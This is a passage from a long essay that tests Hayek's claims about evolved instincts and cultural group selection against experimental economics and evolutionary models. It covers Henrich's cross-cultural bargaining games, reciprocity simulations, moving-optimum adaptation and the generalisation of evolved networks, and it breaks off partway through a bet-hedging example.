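The last column compares a community that buys none of its food and follows a local religion with one that buys all its food and follows Christianity or Islam. After controlling for age, sex, education, income, wealth, household size and community size, Henrich and colleagues found that a 20-percentage-point increase in the share of calories bought was associated with an increase of roughly 2 to 3.4 points in the share offered.

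Across the 15 populations, the share of calories people bought accounted for 52 per cent of the variation in average offers in the dictator game. The Au of New Guinea were an exception, since they bought only 1 per cent of their calories but made fairly high offers. Without them, the figure rises to 71 per cent. Individual offers were much harder to predict, with all the measured variables together explaining only 10 to 14 per cent of the variation in each game.

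The effect of religion on offers is less secure. It disappeared when Henrich and colleagues controlled for continent, partly because so few players followed a local religion, while the relationship between markets and offers remained. Willingness to punish rose with community size instead. The model predicts that people in a community of 50 will most often accept any offer, while people in a community of 5,000 will most often insist on half.

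These results partly support Hayek. Fairness to strangers varies greatly between societies and is most common where people trade most, as one would expect if people learn it. Henrich and colleagues think that for most of human history, exchange beyond the local group involved danger, mistrust and exploitation. If so, even a very old instinct for trade might not have prepared people for a market of strangers.

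But the results fit poorly with Hayek's claim that the demand for equal shares comes from the hunting band. People who lived more like such bands generally gave strangers less, and people in market societies came closest to splitting the money equally. An instinct for sharing may well have begun among people who knew each other, but something learned later, possibly including the norms that make markets work, seems to have extended it to strangers.

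These games are imperfect evidence about politics, since someone who gives away half of a windfall may still oppose taxes on earnings. The experiments also do not establish whether markets teach people to be fair or people who are already fair find it easier to trade. Some players may have doubted that their choices were anonymous, although Henrich and colleagues ran double-blind versions and judged that such doubts were unlikely to explain the main results.

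### Whether generosity in one-off games is a mismatch

A player who gives money to a stranger in a dictator game gets nothing back. One explanation for such giving is that ancestral people nearly always met the same partners again, so people instinctively respond to even a single anonymous encounter as if it were the start of a relationship. On this view, generosity in the laboratory is itself a result of mismatch.

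Ernst Fehr and Joseph Henrich argued against the mismatch explanation in 2003. They pointed out that people behave differently in one-off and repeated games, and that our ancestors would sometimes have met people they would not see again. Edward Hagen and Peter Hammerstein replied in 2006 that anonymous laboratory games are so unlike ancestral life that a mismatch remains plausible. Henrich and colleagues also objected in a 2010 study that a shared instinct misfiring everywhere doesn't obviously explain why people give much more in some societies than in others.

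Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, proposed that generosity can be advantageous even when someone has evidence that an encounter is one-off, because nobody can be certain of never meeting a person again. Someone who wrongly treats a repeated encounter as one-off can lose years of cooperation, which is more than the single favour lost by making the opposite mistake.

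They tested the idea with computer simulations of 500 agents paired in prisoner's dilemmas, in which each player does better in a single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Some pairs met once and others repeatedly, and each agent received an unreliable cue about which kind of pair it was in. Agents could defect throughout or play tit for tat, cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. Agents with higher payoffs left more offspring, and each simulation ran for 10,000 generations.

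Delton and colleagues found in simulations that selection favoured agents who cooperated even when cues suggested that an encounter was one-off. In one set of simulations, agents judged the cues as accurately as possible, and selection changed how often they cooperated when they believed an encounter was one-off. In another set, agents always acted on their beliefs, and selection changed how much evidence they needed before concluding that an encounter was one-off.

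The reason is easier to see with a little algebra. Suppose that cooperating costs c and gives the partner b, and that a repeated encounter lasts n rounds on average. Let p be the probability that the encounter is repeated, and q the probability that the partner is willing to cooperate. Playing tit for tat then pays better than defecting when

pq > c / ((n − 1)(b − c)).

If b is 3, c is 1 and n is 10, the right-hand side is 1/18. When half of partners are willing to cooperate, cooperating is the better choice if the chance of repetition is above one in nine, so someone who is 85 per cent sure of never meeting the other person again should still cooperate.

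Luke McNally and Colin Tanner questioned how far the result would hold with more flexible and forgiving strategies. Delton and colleagues replied that selection should generally favour generosity whenever cooperation benefits both sides and nobody can be sure which encounters are one-off.

If they are right, an unrewarded gift to a stranger may be an error that even a good rule sometimes makes, like the water flea's wasted armour, so it is not in itself evidence of mismatch. There would be a mismatch if modern strangers returned much less often than the cues suggest. In a large city, the chance of meeting again might be only one in a hundred, and a generous habit would then lose money on average, given the numbers above.

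Even that mismatch could be good for a market, because the partner gains more than the generous person loses, and strangers deal with each other more easily if some are willing to take the first risk. A person who treats a stranger like a member of the band may therefore help sustain the extended order.

The simulations don't explain why people in Missouri give more than the Hadza, because the agents' habits changed over thousands of generations rather than within a lifetime. But people could inherit a tendency to take chances on strangers and also learn norms about how much to risk, so each explanation could account for part of the generosity.

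### Intuitions about trade and prices

The instincts most relevant to Hayek's politics may be those behind people's beliefs about the economy. Pascal Boyer and Michael Bang Petersen argued in *Folk-Economic Beliefs* (2018) that mental systems for detecting cheats, forming alliances and recognising ownership make certain beliefs easy to accept. Their examples include beliefs that one country's gain from trade is another's loss, that price controls work as intended, that immigrants take jobs and that scroungers abuse welfare. These beliefs don't all favour the same political side, so even if the theory is right, it doesn't imply that socialism alone appeals to instinct.

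Ben Tappin and two colleagues objected that beliefs about immigration vary a great deal and that many people think immigration helps the economy. Research on zero-sum thinking, the belief that one group's gain must be another's loss, also suggests that experience shapes such beliefs. Sahil Chinoy, Nathan Nunn and colleagues surveyed 20,400 Americans for *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of U.S. Political Differences*, first circulated in 2023. People who thought this way were more likely to support redistribution, as Hayek might have expected, but they were also more likely to support tighter limits on immigration. Respondents' zero-sum thinking was related to whether their families had risen economically, immigrated or been enslaved. An inherited tendency might make zero-sum thinking easy to learn, but it would not by itself explain these differences.

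### How much of Hayek's account survives

In *F. A. Hayek's Thinking in the Light of Evolutionary Science*, Perote-Peña (2025) judges Hayek's evolutionary ideas much more favourably, calling them "almost prophetic". The article appeared in the *Journal of Libertarian Studies*, which is sympathetic to Hayek's politics, though Perote-Peña also warns libertarians about some uses of evolutionary theory. Much of the article's case concerns cultural evolution rather than the instincts themselves.

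The article's evidence on instincts fits Hayek's account less well than its conclusion suggests. Perote-Peña cites estimates that ancestral groups had about 150 members and concludes that the open society is more like face-to-face society than people had thought. This narrows the contrast on which the mismatch argument depends. He nevertheless sees no need to change Hayek's model, because genes and culture could have evolved together. But if the model can fit evidence in either direction, that evidence gives it little support. The figure of 150 may matter less than he thinks, since members of a group that size can still know one another.

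A more modest version of Hayek's premises seems defensible. Many ancestral people probably lived in camps of several dozen but knew hundreds of others, and some may have lived in much larger settlements. They probably passed on a tendency to share with familiar people, but also tendencies to return favours and resist bullies, which can help a market work. Hayek can still say that some instincts conflict with market rules, but not that instinct as a whole does. This evidence does little to test the claim that these instincts have changed little in the last ten thousand years.

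The experiments also can't separate what people inherited from what they learned, because both could affect how adults played. The gap between Hadza and Missouri offers could be entirely learned, or it could come from an inherited disposition that responds to local conditions. Identical offers everywhere wouldn't prove inheritance either, because different societies might teach the same rule. Twin studies would be of limited help, because they measure how far genetic differences explain differences between people, and an instinct that everyone inherits in the same form produces no such differences. Researchers could learn more by studying children whose families had moved from a community with little trade to one with a lot. If the children's offers matched those of their new neighbours, they had probably learned how fair to be to strangers, though the feelings that made this easy to learn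 might still be inherited.

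## The argument that evolved rules deserve trust, and what Hayek claimed for it

Hayek distrusted small-band instincts because selection had shaped them for a way of life that most people have left. He trusted property, contract and other learned rules partly because they too had come through a long process of selection. The evolved-order argument is the inference that something deserves trust because it arose and survived through selection. Scholars disagree about how much Hayek relied on this argument, and his statements of it vary in strength.

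### How rules could spread without anyone understanding them

In *The Fatal Conceit*, Hayek starts from groups that follow different rules. Members follow their group's rules because they grew up with them or fear a god who punishes anyone who breaks them, not because they chose the rules for their effects. Some rules help a group feed more people, and that group then grows, takes in outsiders or pushes its neighbours aside. Its rules come to govern more people, although nobody has worked out why they help.

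Suppose people in one fishing village believe a sea spirit drowns anyone who robs a visiting trader, while people in the next village rob traders whenever they can. Traders keep returning to the first village, bringing tools, salt and news of where dried fish sells well. After a few generations it has several times as many people as its neighbour, and some of the neighbours have moved there or begun to fear the spirit too. The rule against robbery has spread because it helped the village prosper, even though the belief behind it is false.

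This is cultural group selection, in which groups prosper or decline according to their members' practices. Hayek thought it works much faster than genetic evolution, because people pass on habits they acquired during their lives and learn from many people besides their parents.

Steele, in *Hayek's Theory of Cultural Group Selection* (1987), points out that Hayek variously relied on population growth, conquest and imitation to spread the better rules, and that each creates a problem for the theory. Civilisation depends on cities, but through much of history city people had fewer children than country people, often too few to replace themselves. Conquerors often take up the culture of the people they conquer. For example, the grandchildren of the Scandinavians who conquered Normandy spoke only French. Imitation is quicker, but people who copy a richer group have to judge that it is richer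 and guess which of its practices made it so, which is the kind of reasoning the theory was meant to do without.

People can also copy those with prestige without any theory of why they succeed, as newcomers to the honest village might adopt the belief in the spirit along with the honesty. This lets the mechanism work, but people who copy blindly will also pick up useless and harmful habits.

### Three conclusions from survival

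The mechanism could be used to support claims of very different strength:

- A rule that has survived is good.
- A rule that has survived served the group that kept it.
- Anyone who wants to change a rule that has survived has to make the case for changing it.

Hayek denied that survival makes a rule good. Bertrand Russell had objected that, if evolutionary ethics were sound, people should not care what course evolution took, since whatever happened would be best. Hayek answered that he did not think the results of group selection were "necessarily 'good'", any more than he thought cockroaches had moral value for having lasted so long. He also saw no reason to expect the selection of habits to make people happy. He did believe that much of mankind would fall into poverty and die if people gave up the rules behind the extended order. But that argument rests on the consequences of abandoning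 the rules, so it would be just as strong if someone had recently invented them.

He was more guarded about whether survival shows that a rule helped the group. He wrote that it would be wrong to conclude from evolution alone that inherited rules are "always or necessarily conducive to the survival" of those who follow them. He thought economic analysis had to show how they help. One reason for his caution was that rulers had so often interfered with this evolution by force, and authorities that enforced one set of rules had sometimes blocked further improvement.

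Hayek did claim that an understanding of cultural evolution would "shift the benefit of the doubt to established rules" and put the burden of proof on people who want to change them.

These statements all come from the book Bartley edited, but Hayek had made similar concessions long before. Whitman (1998), in *Hayek contra Pangloss on Evolutionary Systems*, quotes him writing in 1960 that a nation may destroy itself by its moral beliefs, and in 1973 that some law that evolved through court decisions may be very bad.

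The burden of proof on a reformer should depend on how often harmful rules survive selection. Suppose someone thinks a rule is equally likely to be helpful or harmful, then learns that it is 300 years old. If 90 per cent of helpful rules last that long and only 10 per cent of harmful ones do, the chance that this one is helpful rises to 90 per cent. If 60 per cent of harmful rules last that long, the chance rises only to 60 per cent. The reformer needs much stronger evidence against the rule when the odds that it is helpful are nine to one than when they are three to two.

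The economist Ulrich Witt gave a reason to expect many harmful rules to last. In *The Evolution of Order and the Role of the Individual*, a review of *The Fatal Conceit*, he argued that rules that leave most members of a group worse off can survive for hundreds or thousands of years when rival groups are equally weak. He added that Hayek's own book describes several such cases. Ancient Egypt is probably one of them. According to Hayek, Egyptians had secure private property by the end of the third dynasty, but it soon began to decay, and the state socialism of the eighteenth dynasty then prevailed for two thousand years. If Hayek was right about Egypt, a system he considered harmful lasted far longer than any modern market economy has.

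### Free riders

A helpful rule might also fail to survive. Vanberg (1986), in *Spontaneous Market Order and Social Rules*, raised this problem for rules that benefit a group but disadvantage the people who follow them. A group whose members make sacrifices for each other may do better than one whose members don't. But within the generous group, free riders do best, because they accept the sacrifices of others and make none. If free riders have more children, or if others copy them, the rule should die out.

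Zywicki (2000), in *Was Hayek Right About Group Selection After All?*, answers with a model by the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson, in which selection works between groups and within them at the same time. The two can have opposite effects, as in this invented example. Let s be the share of cooperators in a group. Each free rider leaves 1 + 2s children, and each cooperator leaves 0.2 fewer. Children take after their parents.

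| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Children per free rider | 2.6 | 1.4 | |
| Children per cooperator | 2.4 | 1.2 | |
| Cooperators in the next generation | 192 of 244 (79%) | 24 of 136 (18%) | 216 of 380 (57%) |

Cooperators' share falls within both groups but rises in the whole population, because group A, which has more of them, grows faster. Once nearly everyone belongs to group A, the decline within it outweighs this gain, and free riders slowly take over. Cooperation persists if new groups keep forming that differ enough from one another, or if people penalize free riding.

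Zywicki concludes that group selection is plausible where a practice benefits the group enough, can spread to new populations and keeps free riding within limits. Whether a particular case meets these conditions depends on the evidence. He describes an experiment in which researchers bred from the hens in the most productive cages instead of from the best individual layers. Annual egg production rose by 160 per cent in six generations, and the hens became less aggressive. In an ordinary flock, some of the best individual layers had been bullies that kept other hens from laying. Because the researchers chose which cages to breed from, the experiment shows that selection among groups can be powerful, but it does not show that such selection produced contract law.

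Respect for property and contract is easier to explain than pure self-sacrifice. Courts and neighbours punish thieves and cheats, so keeping the rules is often in a person's own interest. But people can enforce a harmful rule just as firmly as a helpful one. If a rule survives because people punish those who break it, its survival is only indirect evidence that it does any good.

Some rules last even when nobody is punished for breaking them. Vanberg pointed out that once a group has settled on a rule for coordinating its members, it may never move spontaneously to a better one. If every merchant in a region measures grain in the same clumsy unit, a better unit is no use to the first merchant who adopts it. *The Evolution of the Market* suggests that a theory of this kind should perhaps explain the survival of rules rather than of groups of people. A rule could then survive because people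 keep following it, even if it isn't especially good for them.

### Whether Hayek thought that whatever survives is best

Several critics have called Hayek's theory Panglossian, after the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists that this is the best of all possible worlds. Whitman replies that even biological evolution doesn't produce the best possible organisms, so a theory of cultural evolution need not imply the best possible rules. To reach the optimum, evolution would need unlimited time, so that every useful variant eventually turned up. It would also need a stable environment set from outside, so that the same variants stayed useful.

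Neither condition holds. Organisms change their surroundings, and this can change which traits are advantageous. Whitman notes that trait B may replace A, C may replace B, and A may then replace C. Rules can have similar effects. A rule that makes trade safe brings strangers into a town, and the town may then need different rules about lodging, debt and disease.

Whitman adds several ways evolution goes wrong even when conditions are steady. Useless or harmful traits, like the human appendix, can linger. A trait can also spread merely because its gene sits close to the gene for a useful one. He suggests that fantastic beliefs about nature may likewise spread along with a religion's useful practices. He offers his cultural examples as suggestions, not established cases.

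Denis (2002), in *Was Hayek a Panglossian evolutionary theorist?*, replies that Whitman has answered the wrong charge. Hayek could admit that many existing rules are bad and still assume that the process producing them is benign. Denis reads Hayek's disclaimers in context to show that he did assume this. When Hayek said that evolved rules were open to criticism, he gave coercive interference with their evolution as the reason. He also wrote that economists need to show how spontaneous rules promote survival, which assumes that they do. In 1960, soon after warning that a nation may destroy itself by its moral beliefs, he added that a free society would face "little danger" of this, because groups with impractical ideals would decline and others would take their place.

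Denis seems broadly right, and his reading of the 1960 passage is hard to answer, but the other passages fit his account less well. Hayek introduced the point about coercion with the words "if for no other reason", which allows for other reasons. In 1973 he wrote that the spontaneous growth of law may "lead into an impasse from which it cannot extricate itself", and that legislators may then have to step in. The most common cause, he thought, was that members of a particular class had controlled the law's development. Denis treats this as the state corrupting a good process. But the process Hayek had been praising was judges deciding one case after another, so Hayek did admit that it could go wrong by itself.

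Denis also rejects group selection more firmly than his own argument requires. He says rules for socially desirable behaviour can succeed only if individuals have an incentive to follow them. Punishing cheats could provide that incentive.

The dispute matters for policy. Denis observes that people who see a bad rule as a passing fault in a benign process tend to wait or make small adjustments, while people who think the process is indifferent to human welfare are readier for prompt and perhaps radical reform.

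### Why trust rules more than instincts?

Instincts that evolved in small bands, such as the urge to share food, have survived far longer than any law of contract. If long survival shifts the burden of proof to critics, then critics of that urge should bear at least as heavy a burden as critics of the rule against breach of contract.

The economist Robin Hanson raises a related difficulty in *More Fatal Conceits*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argues that cultural evolution also produced the modern interest in socialism and governments that restrict markets, so the same reasoning would suggest that these are adaptive too. Hanson thinks Hayek really relied on economic theory and on the wealth of societies with markets. He seems right, since Hayek's case against socialism also rested on economics.

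The burden of proof also falls on people with different politics. Public pensions have lasted for generations in many countries, so anyone who wants to abolish them would seem to bear it too. Hayek could object that governments imposed the pensions, but governments also wrote and enforced a great deal of property law, and he didn't regard that as a reason to distrust property.

Hayek could defend trusting the market's rules more than instincts by saying that selection fitted the rules to trade among strangers and the instincts to life in bands. This is his best defence, but it applies only to rules shaped under conditions like today's. Steele stresses that selection adapts a practice only to the environment in which the selection took place, and that any recent change reopens the question of whether the practice fits. Hayek traced secure private property to the ancient Mediterranean, where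 nobody had to decide who owned a computer program or a radio frequency. A custom that arose last year did so under present conditions, but it hasn't been tested yet. A rule deserves trust after a long trial in conditions like the present ones, and few rules can have had such a trial where conditions change quickly.

Another possible reason to trust evolved rules is that people can change them much faster than selection can change instincts. The speed depends on how the rules spread. Steele argues that cultural selection would be slower than genetic selection among individuals if groups with bad rules had to die out and be replaced by colonists from groups with better ones. Imitation can be fast, but people tend to copy what appeals to them, so it can spread attractive mistakes as quickly as rules that suit new conditions.

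Competition might also justify trusting evolved rules more than instincts. Hayek wrote that continuing competition is necessary "even to preserve existing achievements". Rules still compete with other rules, while most of the bands in which the instincts formed are gone. But competition tests rules only if there are enough separate groups with different rules. Steele points out that there were never thousands of Englands, with the unsuccessful ones dying off. England was a single society that changed, largely through the plans of statesmen, conflicts between factions and improvised answers to new problems. Modern nations also borrow so much from each other that one nation's success doesn't test its rules in isolation.

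Hanson argues that over the last few centuries cultures have become less varied, selection has weakened, and both cultures and their environments have changed faster. If he is right, the world has become more like group A with no group B to make up for what goes wrong in it.

### Learned rules that no longer fit

David Sloan Wilson writes in the online magazine TVOL that culture can repair genetic mismatches, as warm clothing does in cold climates, but can also have mismatches of its own. His example is religions that preach dominion over the earth when people need more sustainable practices. The teaching might have helped a small population clear land and later encouraged a large one to ruin it. Wilson offers this as an illustration and gives no evidence of how much damage the teaching does.

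Imitation can create a mismatch immediately, because it moves a practice from the society that shaped it to another. Steele mentions the cargo cults of the Pacific, whose members chose which Western practices to copy but had a mistaken theory of why the West succeeded. The copied practice may match the original, but the institutions that made it useful are missing.

The fall in European birth rates after industrialisation is better documented. Whitman takes the case from Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, who studied cultural transmission. Women learned the habit of having fewer children from one another, and it spread even though women with larger families left more daughters. If women had simply inherited the disposition, it should have died out wherever people could raise more children.

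Whitman explains this by separating two kinds of selection. Psychological selection depends on whether people find a practice attractive, useful or easy to copy. Environmental selection depends on how the practice affects their survival and reproduction. Psychological selection favoured small families after industrialisation because they appealed to women and made financial sense. Environmental selection had little effect for a long time because better sanitation and food supply kept the population growing anyway.

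Which habit counts as the misfit depends on the standard. The older habit of having many children no longer suited the parents' own purposes, because industrial life had made large families less attractive. The new habit of having fewer children was the misfit if the standard is population growth, one of Hayek's two main measures of a group's success. Steele observed in 1987 that the most technologically advanced societies faced declining populations without immigration. The same societies were doing very well by Hayek's other main measure, wealth.

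The case is also evidence against a simple reading of Hayek's mechanism. A practice spread widely among some of the richest people in the world because individuals preferred it, not because it made their groups more numerous. *Is market liberalism adaptive?* goes further, arguing that market-liberal morality itself has maladaptive tendencies and is too weak to create adaptive groups.

Hayek accepted that learned rules could go out of date. He thought new factual knowledge had removed some of the foundation of traditional sexual morality, and he expected substantial changes there. He thought even the rules of property, which he most wanted to defend, needed revision, because the Roman idea of property as a right to use or abuse a thing however the owner likes was too simple for an efficient market economy.

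### Trusting a rule and trusting the process that revises it

Someone can trust a process that keeps finding and replacing bad rules without trusting every rule it has produced so far. In the same way, a traveller can rely on a publisher that corrects its maps every year while knowing that this year's map contains mistakes.

Hayek's strongest statements are about the process by which rules evolve. He called competition "a procedure of discovery" that leads people to respond to new situations without intending to. He wrote that complex structures contain a means of correction, though nobody can predict where the corrections will lead. He also said he was "entirely in favour of experimentation" and wanted much more freedom than conservative governments usually allow. He thought reformers should check each rule against the rest of the system and fix its faults piece by piece.

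Steele objects that piecemeal reform doesn't fit with group selection. If selection tested whole sets of rules, changing one rule creates an untested combination. Making the rules more consistent also doesn't necessarily make them work better, since the most adaptive morality might be full of absurdities.

Whitman defends small changes on different grounds. People know something about the system they live in and very little about systems unlike it, so they are more likely to judge a small change correctly than a large one. This is a sensible reason for caution, but it rests on the limits of people's knowledge, not on the merits of evolved rules. Whitman accepts that a very different system might work better and might be reachable only through radical change, so evolution alone can't settle the argument about socialism.

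The process itself deserves trust only if people have real alternatives, some way to compare the results, and the power to abandon a failing rule. Hayek came close to saying this in 1960. In the passage that Denis quotes, he says ideals correct themselves only in a society where they "are not enforced on all". A government that bans every alternative to its own schools prevents this correction, and so does a private monopoly that buys up every rival. A city preserves some of it by trying a new rule on rents while its neighbours keep the old one, and publishing what happens to rents and empty flats.

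Even when groups are free to try different practices, a group's success or failure may not show whether its practices benefit society. People had offered Steele the failure of hippy communes and producers' cooperatives as examples of Hayekian selection at work. He replied that these groups were parts of a wider society, so they might have benefited everyone and still failed. A group can also flourish while it harms others, as a factory does when it saves money by polluting a river that people downstream drink from. Competition corrects such a practice only if the people it harms have some influence over whether it continues.

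Correction can be painful as well as unreliable. In Hayek's mechanism, a group with bad rules may lose them only by declining, and its members suffer while it does. Witt therefore thought that people should evaluate rules rationally rather than leave the job to group selection. He proposed studying which rules had helped societies succeed in the past and using that knowledge to judge new ones. Hayek's theory is compatible with this, because a deliberate change can succeed or fail in competition just as an accidental one can.

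## What evolutionary theory says about fit to a changing environment

How far we should trust instincts or inherited rules depends partly on how well selection adapts them to changing conditions. Biologists have studied this most closely for inherited traits, using models in which the best value of a trait keeps shifting. Other models cover fluctuating environments and people who copy their elders instead of working things out for themselves.

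### Chasing a moving target

Imagine a population of birds for which the best date to lay eggs gets steadily earlier because spring comes sooner. Michael Lynch and Russell Lande analysed this kind of situation in 1993 with the moving-optimum model. The optimum is the trait value with the highest fitness, and it moves by k each generation. Selection pulls the population's average after it, closing a fraction s of the gap. If the gap is now L, the gap one generation later is

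L′ = (1 − s)L + k.

At first the gap is small, selection is weak and the population falls behind. As the gap widens, selection closes more of it each generation. The gap stops growing when sL = k, so the steady lag is

L = k/s.

From then on the population evolves exactly as fast as its environment changes, but it never catches up. Its fitness, compared with that of a population at the optimum, is

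W = exp(−L²/2V),

where V measures how tolerant selection is of individuals that differ from the optimum. With s = 0.025 and V = 20, the results are:

| Movement of the optimum per generation (k) | Steady lag | Relative fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.00005 |

Suppose each member of a perfectly adapted population leaves two surviving offspring. The population shrinks once its relative fitness drops below one half, which happens at a lag of about 5.3. The fastest change it can survive is therefore about 0.13 per generation. At 0.5 per generation, it would start to shrink after about 12 generations and die out long before its lag reached 20.

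More tolerant selection, meaning a larger V, lowers fitness here because it also reduces s. *Eco‐evolutionary community turnover following environmental change* uses a formula from Lynch and Lande in which the lag equals kV divided by the genetic variance, the inherited variation in the trait. Doubling V to 40 therefore halves s. At k = 0.05, the lag doubles to 4 and fitness falls from 0.90 to 0.82. Kopp and Matuszewski (2013), in *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, call weak selection with a moving optimum a "slippery slope", because it lets a population fall far behind the optimum before pulling it back. Very strong selection is also dangerous, since it removes many individuals even when the average trait value is at the optimum.

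The model assumes that many genes each have a small effect on the trait, that the population is large and that its genetic variance stays constant. More realistic versions often predict worse prospects for the population. In *Polygenic adaptation in changing environments* (2018), the lag is constant in a simple model but keeps growing in a fuller genetic one. Kopp, Nassar and Pardoux, in *Phenotypic lag and population extinction in the moving-optimum model*, show that the lag fluctuates at random, so a population eventually dies out even if it could tolerate the average lag. But Kopp and Matuszewski report that genetic variance can rise as much as fourfold in large populations once the optimum starts moving, because rare variants become common. The increase speeds up adaptation, though it may come too late if the environment changes fast.

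According to *Failure of the fittest* (Hall, Forien and colleagues, 2026), populations that reproduce asexually have a further problem because their members cannot combine useful genes from different lineages. The whole population therefore eventually descends from its fittest individuals. If the environment changes so fast that no living individual has the best trait, the population collapses, even at speeds that were safe in earlier models. Larger populations are more likely to contain an individual with that trait, but the size they need rises very steeply with the speed of change. The leading term of the paper's formula implies that if 1,000 individuals are enough at one speed, about a trillion are needed at twice that speed.

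### A sudden change

Now suppose the optimum jumps 8 units in one generation and then stays there. The population in the example starts with a relative fitness of 0.20, so each member leaves 0.4 offspring on average. It takes 17 generations to adapt enough to stop shrinking, and by then it has fallen to about a thousandth of its original size. A population of a million would drop to about 1,000 and recover, while a population of 500 would probably die out. If the optimum had moved the same 8 units at 0.05 per generation, the change would have taken 160 generations and neither population would have shrunk.

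A sudden change is in one respect easier to survive than a continuing one, because the optimum stops moving afterward. Kopp and Matuszewski point out that a population can fail to replace itself for a while after a sudden change and still recover. If the optimum keeps moving, a population that has fallen too far behind cannot catch up.

Slower change is not always safer for populations that depend on existing variants rather than new mutations. *Slower environmental change hinders adaptation from standing genetic variation* explains that such a population may lose the variants suited to extreme conditions before those conditions arrive, especially if selection acts against them in the meantime.

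### Speed limits, and the time since people lived in bands

Biologists often put the fastest sustainable change at about a tenth of a standard deviation per generation, where the standard deviation measures how much individuals in the population typically differ. In *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change*, Pagel, Gardner and Meade (2025) estimate a lower limit of 2 to 4 per cent of a standard deviation per generation. They simulated 119,984 populations of 1,000 individuals, taking most of their characteristics from studies of wild species. Only 5.1 per cent survived 240,000 generations of steady change, and half were extinct within 141. The survival rate is less useful than the estimated limit because it depends on the speeds the researchers chose to try, many of which were very fast.

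Faster change is possible, but it usually reduces the population. Pagel and colleagues cite breeders who raised the number of bristles on fruit flies by about a fifth of a standard deviation per generation for 75 to 90 generations. The breeders restored the population's numbers after each round of selection, but no one does this for wild populations. Kopp and Matuszewski mention a drought in which the average beak size of Darwin's finches increased by 0.66 standard deviations while 85 per cent of the birds died.

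Populations can therefore adapt visibly and still be at risk. Dutch great tits lay earlier in warm springs, so that their breeding coincides with the peak in caterpillars. In a study that Kopp and Matuszewski describe, Phillip Gienapp and colleagues estimated that, despite this flexibility, even mild global warming would shift the best laying date at close to the fastest rate the population could sustain. *Adaptive responses of animals to climate change are most likely insufficient* makes a similar comparison for the seasonal timing of other wild animals.

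These speeds also bear on Hayek's claim that genes have had too little time to adapt to life outside small bands. At 2 per cent of a standard deviation per generation, a trait could move by 2 standard deviations in the 100 generations he allowed for most people's ancestors, and by 10 in the 500 he allowed for the first to leave the bands. Either change would be large, so the number of generations alone doesn't show that human instincts stayed the same. They may have stayed the same because settled life didn't consistently favour different instincts, or because the differences between people were not heritable enough. Hayek's claim is much more plausible for industrial markets, because only about ten generations have passed since the Industrial Revolution, enough for a fifth of a standard deviation at the same speed.

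### Environments that vary in familiar ways

Many environments fluctuate instead of changing in one direction. Lynch, Gabriel and Wood (1991), in *Adaptive and demographic responses of plankton populations to environmental change*, modelled plankton whose best trait value rises and falls over the year. The population keeps evolving towards this optimum but always lags behind it. In one of their examples, the formula implies that the population's average trait value swings only half as far as the optimum and trails it by about two months. With a much smaller supply of mutations, the average swings only 6 per cent as far. The traits of such populations match recent or average conditions better than present ones.

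A population could do better if it kept a record of past environments and could switch quickly between adaptations to them. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, tested whether selection can produce this ability. They simulated the evolution of small electronic circuits with four inputs and one output. A circuit's fitness was the share of possible input combinations for which it gave the right output. Some populations had the same goal throughout, such as reporting whether the first two inputs differ or the last two differ. Other populations got a new goal every 20 generations, always built from familiar parts. For example, "the first two differ" might become "the first two are the same" while the rest stayed unchanged.

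After a few thousand generations, the populations with varied goals could adapt to a goal they had faced before with one or two mutations, often within a single generation. Populations that had evolved under a fixed goal took about a dozen times as many generations to adapt to a new goal made of the same parts. The varied populations had evolved circuits with a separate section for each part of the goal, and a single mutation could switch a section from one task to another.

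The researchers then tried goals that neither kind of population had met. They put equal numbers of individuals from both histories in competition and recorded whose descendants took over:

| New goal | Contests won by populations with a varied history |
|---|---|
| Familiar parts in a new combination | about 75% |
| One unfamiliar part, the rest unchanged | about 70% |
| A random goal of similar difficulty | about half |

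So a history of varied goals helped the circuits adapt to new goals that shared the structure of the old ones, but gave no advantage when that structure was missing. Parter and colleagues also ran the experiment on simulated RNA molecules, with folded shapes as the goals. A varied history again helped with new combinations of familiar parts, but made no significant difference when one part of the shape was new. Populations whose goals switched between unrelated tasks usually did not evolve a solution that could adapt quickly to both.

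These circuits can switch, but they usually contain more components than the current goal requires. When the researchers held the goal constant and slightly favoured smaller circuits, most of the advantage disappeared within a few tens of generations. A varied past may therefore help little if a long stable period followed it.

### Learning too much from the past

A machine learning system overfits when it memorises its training examples, including their accidental details, and misses the general pattern. In *How evolution learns to generalise*, Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) argue that evolution can overfit too. They simulated a network of genes that turn one another up or down as an embryo develops. The target was an insect-like body with four features, such as wings and antennae, each present or absent. The full set had eight bodies, but selection favoured only three of them, one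 at a time. The researchers then gave the evolved networks random starting conditions to see which bodies the networks tended to produce.

The results depended on how often the target changed. When it changed every 2 generations, the network settled on one compromise body that matched none of the three targets. When it changed every 4 million generations, the network produced only the first target. At 40,000 generations, it produced all three targets and, much less often, three other bodies from the set that selection had never favoured. The network did not produce the whole set at any speed.

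Longer evolution made this worse. At first the networks got better at producing both the past targets and the rest of the set. Later they kept improving on the past targets but got worse at producing the others. Random noise in the targets delayed this decline. The best remedy was to penalize each connection between genes, so that selection removed unnecessary connections. With a moderate penalty, networks that had evolved on only three bodies could produce all eight. If the penalty was too high, they learned nothing.

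The penalty on connections worked because it removed accidental links between features. If two features happened to occur together in all three targets, a network with many connections could end up producing them only together. The four features in this set were independent, so a simpler network was also more accurate. It would have been less accurate if some features had to occur together.

The networks faced the same three targets with and without the cost, but only some of them generalised fully. So a long record of success in varied conditions is not enough to show that a disposition will cope with new ones, even closely related ones. It also matters whether selection favoured the general pattern or only the examples. Very rapid change can favour simplicity too. *Fitness and Overfitness* (2025) reports simulations in which complex groups of strategies nearly always included the best one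 for the current environment, but the environment changed again before that strategy could spread.

### Spreading the risk

When an environment changes too quickly and unpredictably for a population to keep up, selection may favour a disposition that does worse on average but avoids disasters. Biologists call this bet-hedging. In a standard example, described in *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty*, desert annuals keep some of their seeds dormant in the soil even when conditions are good, so that a drought can't kill them all.

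Suppose a seed that sprouts produces 4 seeds in a wet year and an average of 0.2 in a dry one, while a dormant seed survives without reproducing. Two kinds of plant each start with 100 seeds.

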